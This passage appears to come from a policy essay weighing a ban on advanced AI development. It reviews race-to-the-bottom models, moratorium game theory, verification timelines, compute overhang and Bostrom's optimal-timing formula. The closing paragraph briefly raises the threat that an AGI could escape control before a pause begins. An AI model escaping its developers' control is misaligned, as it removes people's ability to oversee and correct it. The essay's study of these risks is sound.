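The risk of legal development depends partly on how hard developers race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

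The model also gives every team the same level of enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

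With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and five teams have an 80 percent chance. Halving enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60 percent. At full enmity, if every team knows every other team's ability, the chances rise to 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

This gives some support to a ban, which would leave fewer teams. The remaining teams would be hidden and know little about each other, which is also safer in the model. But they might be more hostile than today's companies. The danger also depends on how much ability matters compared with precautions, which the model does not fix. If ability matters enough, the danger disappears however many teams compete.

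Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't really describe regulated development, because every team freely chooses its own precautions. A legal minimum for safety would prevent the race from pushing safety below that level. They also suggest agreements that move teams away from the equilibrium. Their result is better read as a warning about what happens if regulators publish how close the companies are but can't stop them from reducing their precautions.

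### Whether rival governments would cheat

The chance that secret development succeeds depends partly on whether governments want to cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The most important number is C, the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely. In a simplified case, a state that was sure to win the race would have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative when C is above about 5.7.

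If both governments think C is high enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If both think it is low, they race. Between these extremes, both may be willing to pause but not trust each other, or the leading state may pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake. The last case is the most likely to produce a secret project under a ban.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as people become more worried. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. More importantly, their model doesn't include verification. It can show when a government would want to comply, but that government may still break the agreement if it can't tell whether its rival is complying.

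*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating how much warning a country would have. In the main example, two countries pause while one is six months behind the other. The country behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so if it cheats while the leader stands still, it needs 12 months to catch up. But computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, and two years into the pause a cheater could catch up in less than six months.

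With less warning, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible and a serious problem for a ban meant to last decades. Stopping the growth of computing capacity would remove the cause of this problem in Gan's model. The MIRI draft would only partly do this, since it would track new chips but let factories keep making them.

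Regulated development has a similar weakness if only one country adopts it. Gan finds that a limit on monthly risk, or a delay before new models can be used for research, lowers the leading country's risk but raises the world's risk if the other country keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, so its rival can catch up when AI is already very capable. The delay resembles the waiting period Amodei wants, so his proposal might also need an international agreement to work.

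### Overhang

Chips and methods could accumulate during a ban, allowing AI abilities to jump suddenly once somebody broke it or governments lifted it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that is then lifted completely. If hardware had kept improving, companies could immediately train models with far more compute than before, and several years of progress might happen all at once.

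Gan's equations suggest how sudden this could be. Gan assumes that a company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the company paused at the start of that period for five years while its computing capacity kept doubling every six months, the equations imply that it would need only about one month after resuming. Regulators and testers would have almost no time to respond to what they found.

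The jump could still be less dangerous than no ban. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Companies that resumed work after five years of research would be much better prepared, though anyone who broke the ban might not use that research.

AI Impacts found no clear example of an overhang in other technologies. This weakens the claim that restraint normally ends in a sudden jump, but people have rarely stopped a technology worldwide and then released it all at once.

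Opinions also differ on whether chips would accumulate during a ban. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a pause buys time in many cases and that hardware progress depends on demand from the leading AI companies. A commenter objected that Nvidia began with video-game graphics and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. The objection is convincing if a ban leaves existing AI in use, since hospitals and banks would keep buying chips.

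A ban could best address the worry about overhang by limiting chips and research as well as training. If it stopped only the largest training runs, computing capacity might still double every six months and methods might become three times more efficient each year. After five years, developers could then train with the equivalent of about 250,000 times more compute. If governments instead froze the number of chips and slowed efficiency gains to 20% a year, the increase would be only about 2.5-fold. The increase under the MIRI draft would fall somewhere between these two figures.

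How the ban ends matters as much as how many chips and methods have accumulated. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the questions of whether the limits would end suddenly or gradually, and whether companies would catch up to where they would have been or resume their old pace. Governments that chose to end a ban could raise the training limit in small steps. A hidden group would break the ban suddenly but would have only its own chips, so it would benefit mainly from the accumulated methods. A large country that openly left the agreement would be the worst case, because it could start using all its data centres for training at once.

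### What delay is worth

The model includes whether a catastrophe happens but not when. Suppose a ban held for 20 years and then failed, and strong AI then had the same 10 percent chance of killing everyone as it would have had without the ban. The ban would have no value in the model. But it would have delayed any catastrophe by 20 years, which at a 10 percent risk is an average gain of two years of life for everyone alive. It would also have delayed any benefits of strong AI by 20 years.

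In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting does enormous harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy, compared with never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

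That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. It also ignores the option of waiting until the technology is safer, which Bostrom considers next. He gives the best delay as

t = (1/k)·ln[p(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, k is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A negative result means people should launch immediately.

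Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that time, so his model overstates how many would die during a short delay. The table shows how much this matters if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent each year.

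| Risk of launching today | Best delay, 2.5% death rate | Best delay, 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 19 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the longer delays, because death rates would rise as people now alive aged. Even so, with a realistic death rate for the next few years, a delay of several years looks sensible at levels of risk that many experts accept, though neither column supports a permanent ban.

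*Optimal timing for superintelligence* also counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue this is the correct view. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) looked at humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. Waiting makes AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might remove. If those dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as another year of safety work cut the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is much lower than Bostrom's. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to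 accept a risk of a few percent.

The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is usually to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive at that point, because researchers could test the actual system. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He warns that an international prohibition could become permanent, or could leave development to secret programmes and uncooperative states.

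Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, they argue, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more invasive measures. Bostrom's plan relies on companies recognising AGI, keeping it secure and choosing not to deploy it while rivals are a few months behind. If companies can do this, a late pause gets more safety from each month of delay than an early one, but otherwise the system may escape or be stolen before the pause begins.
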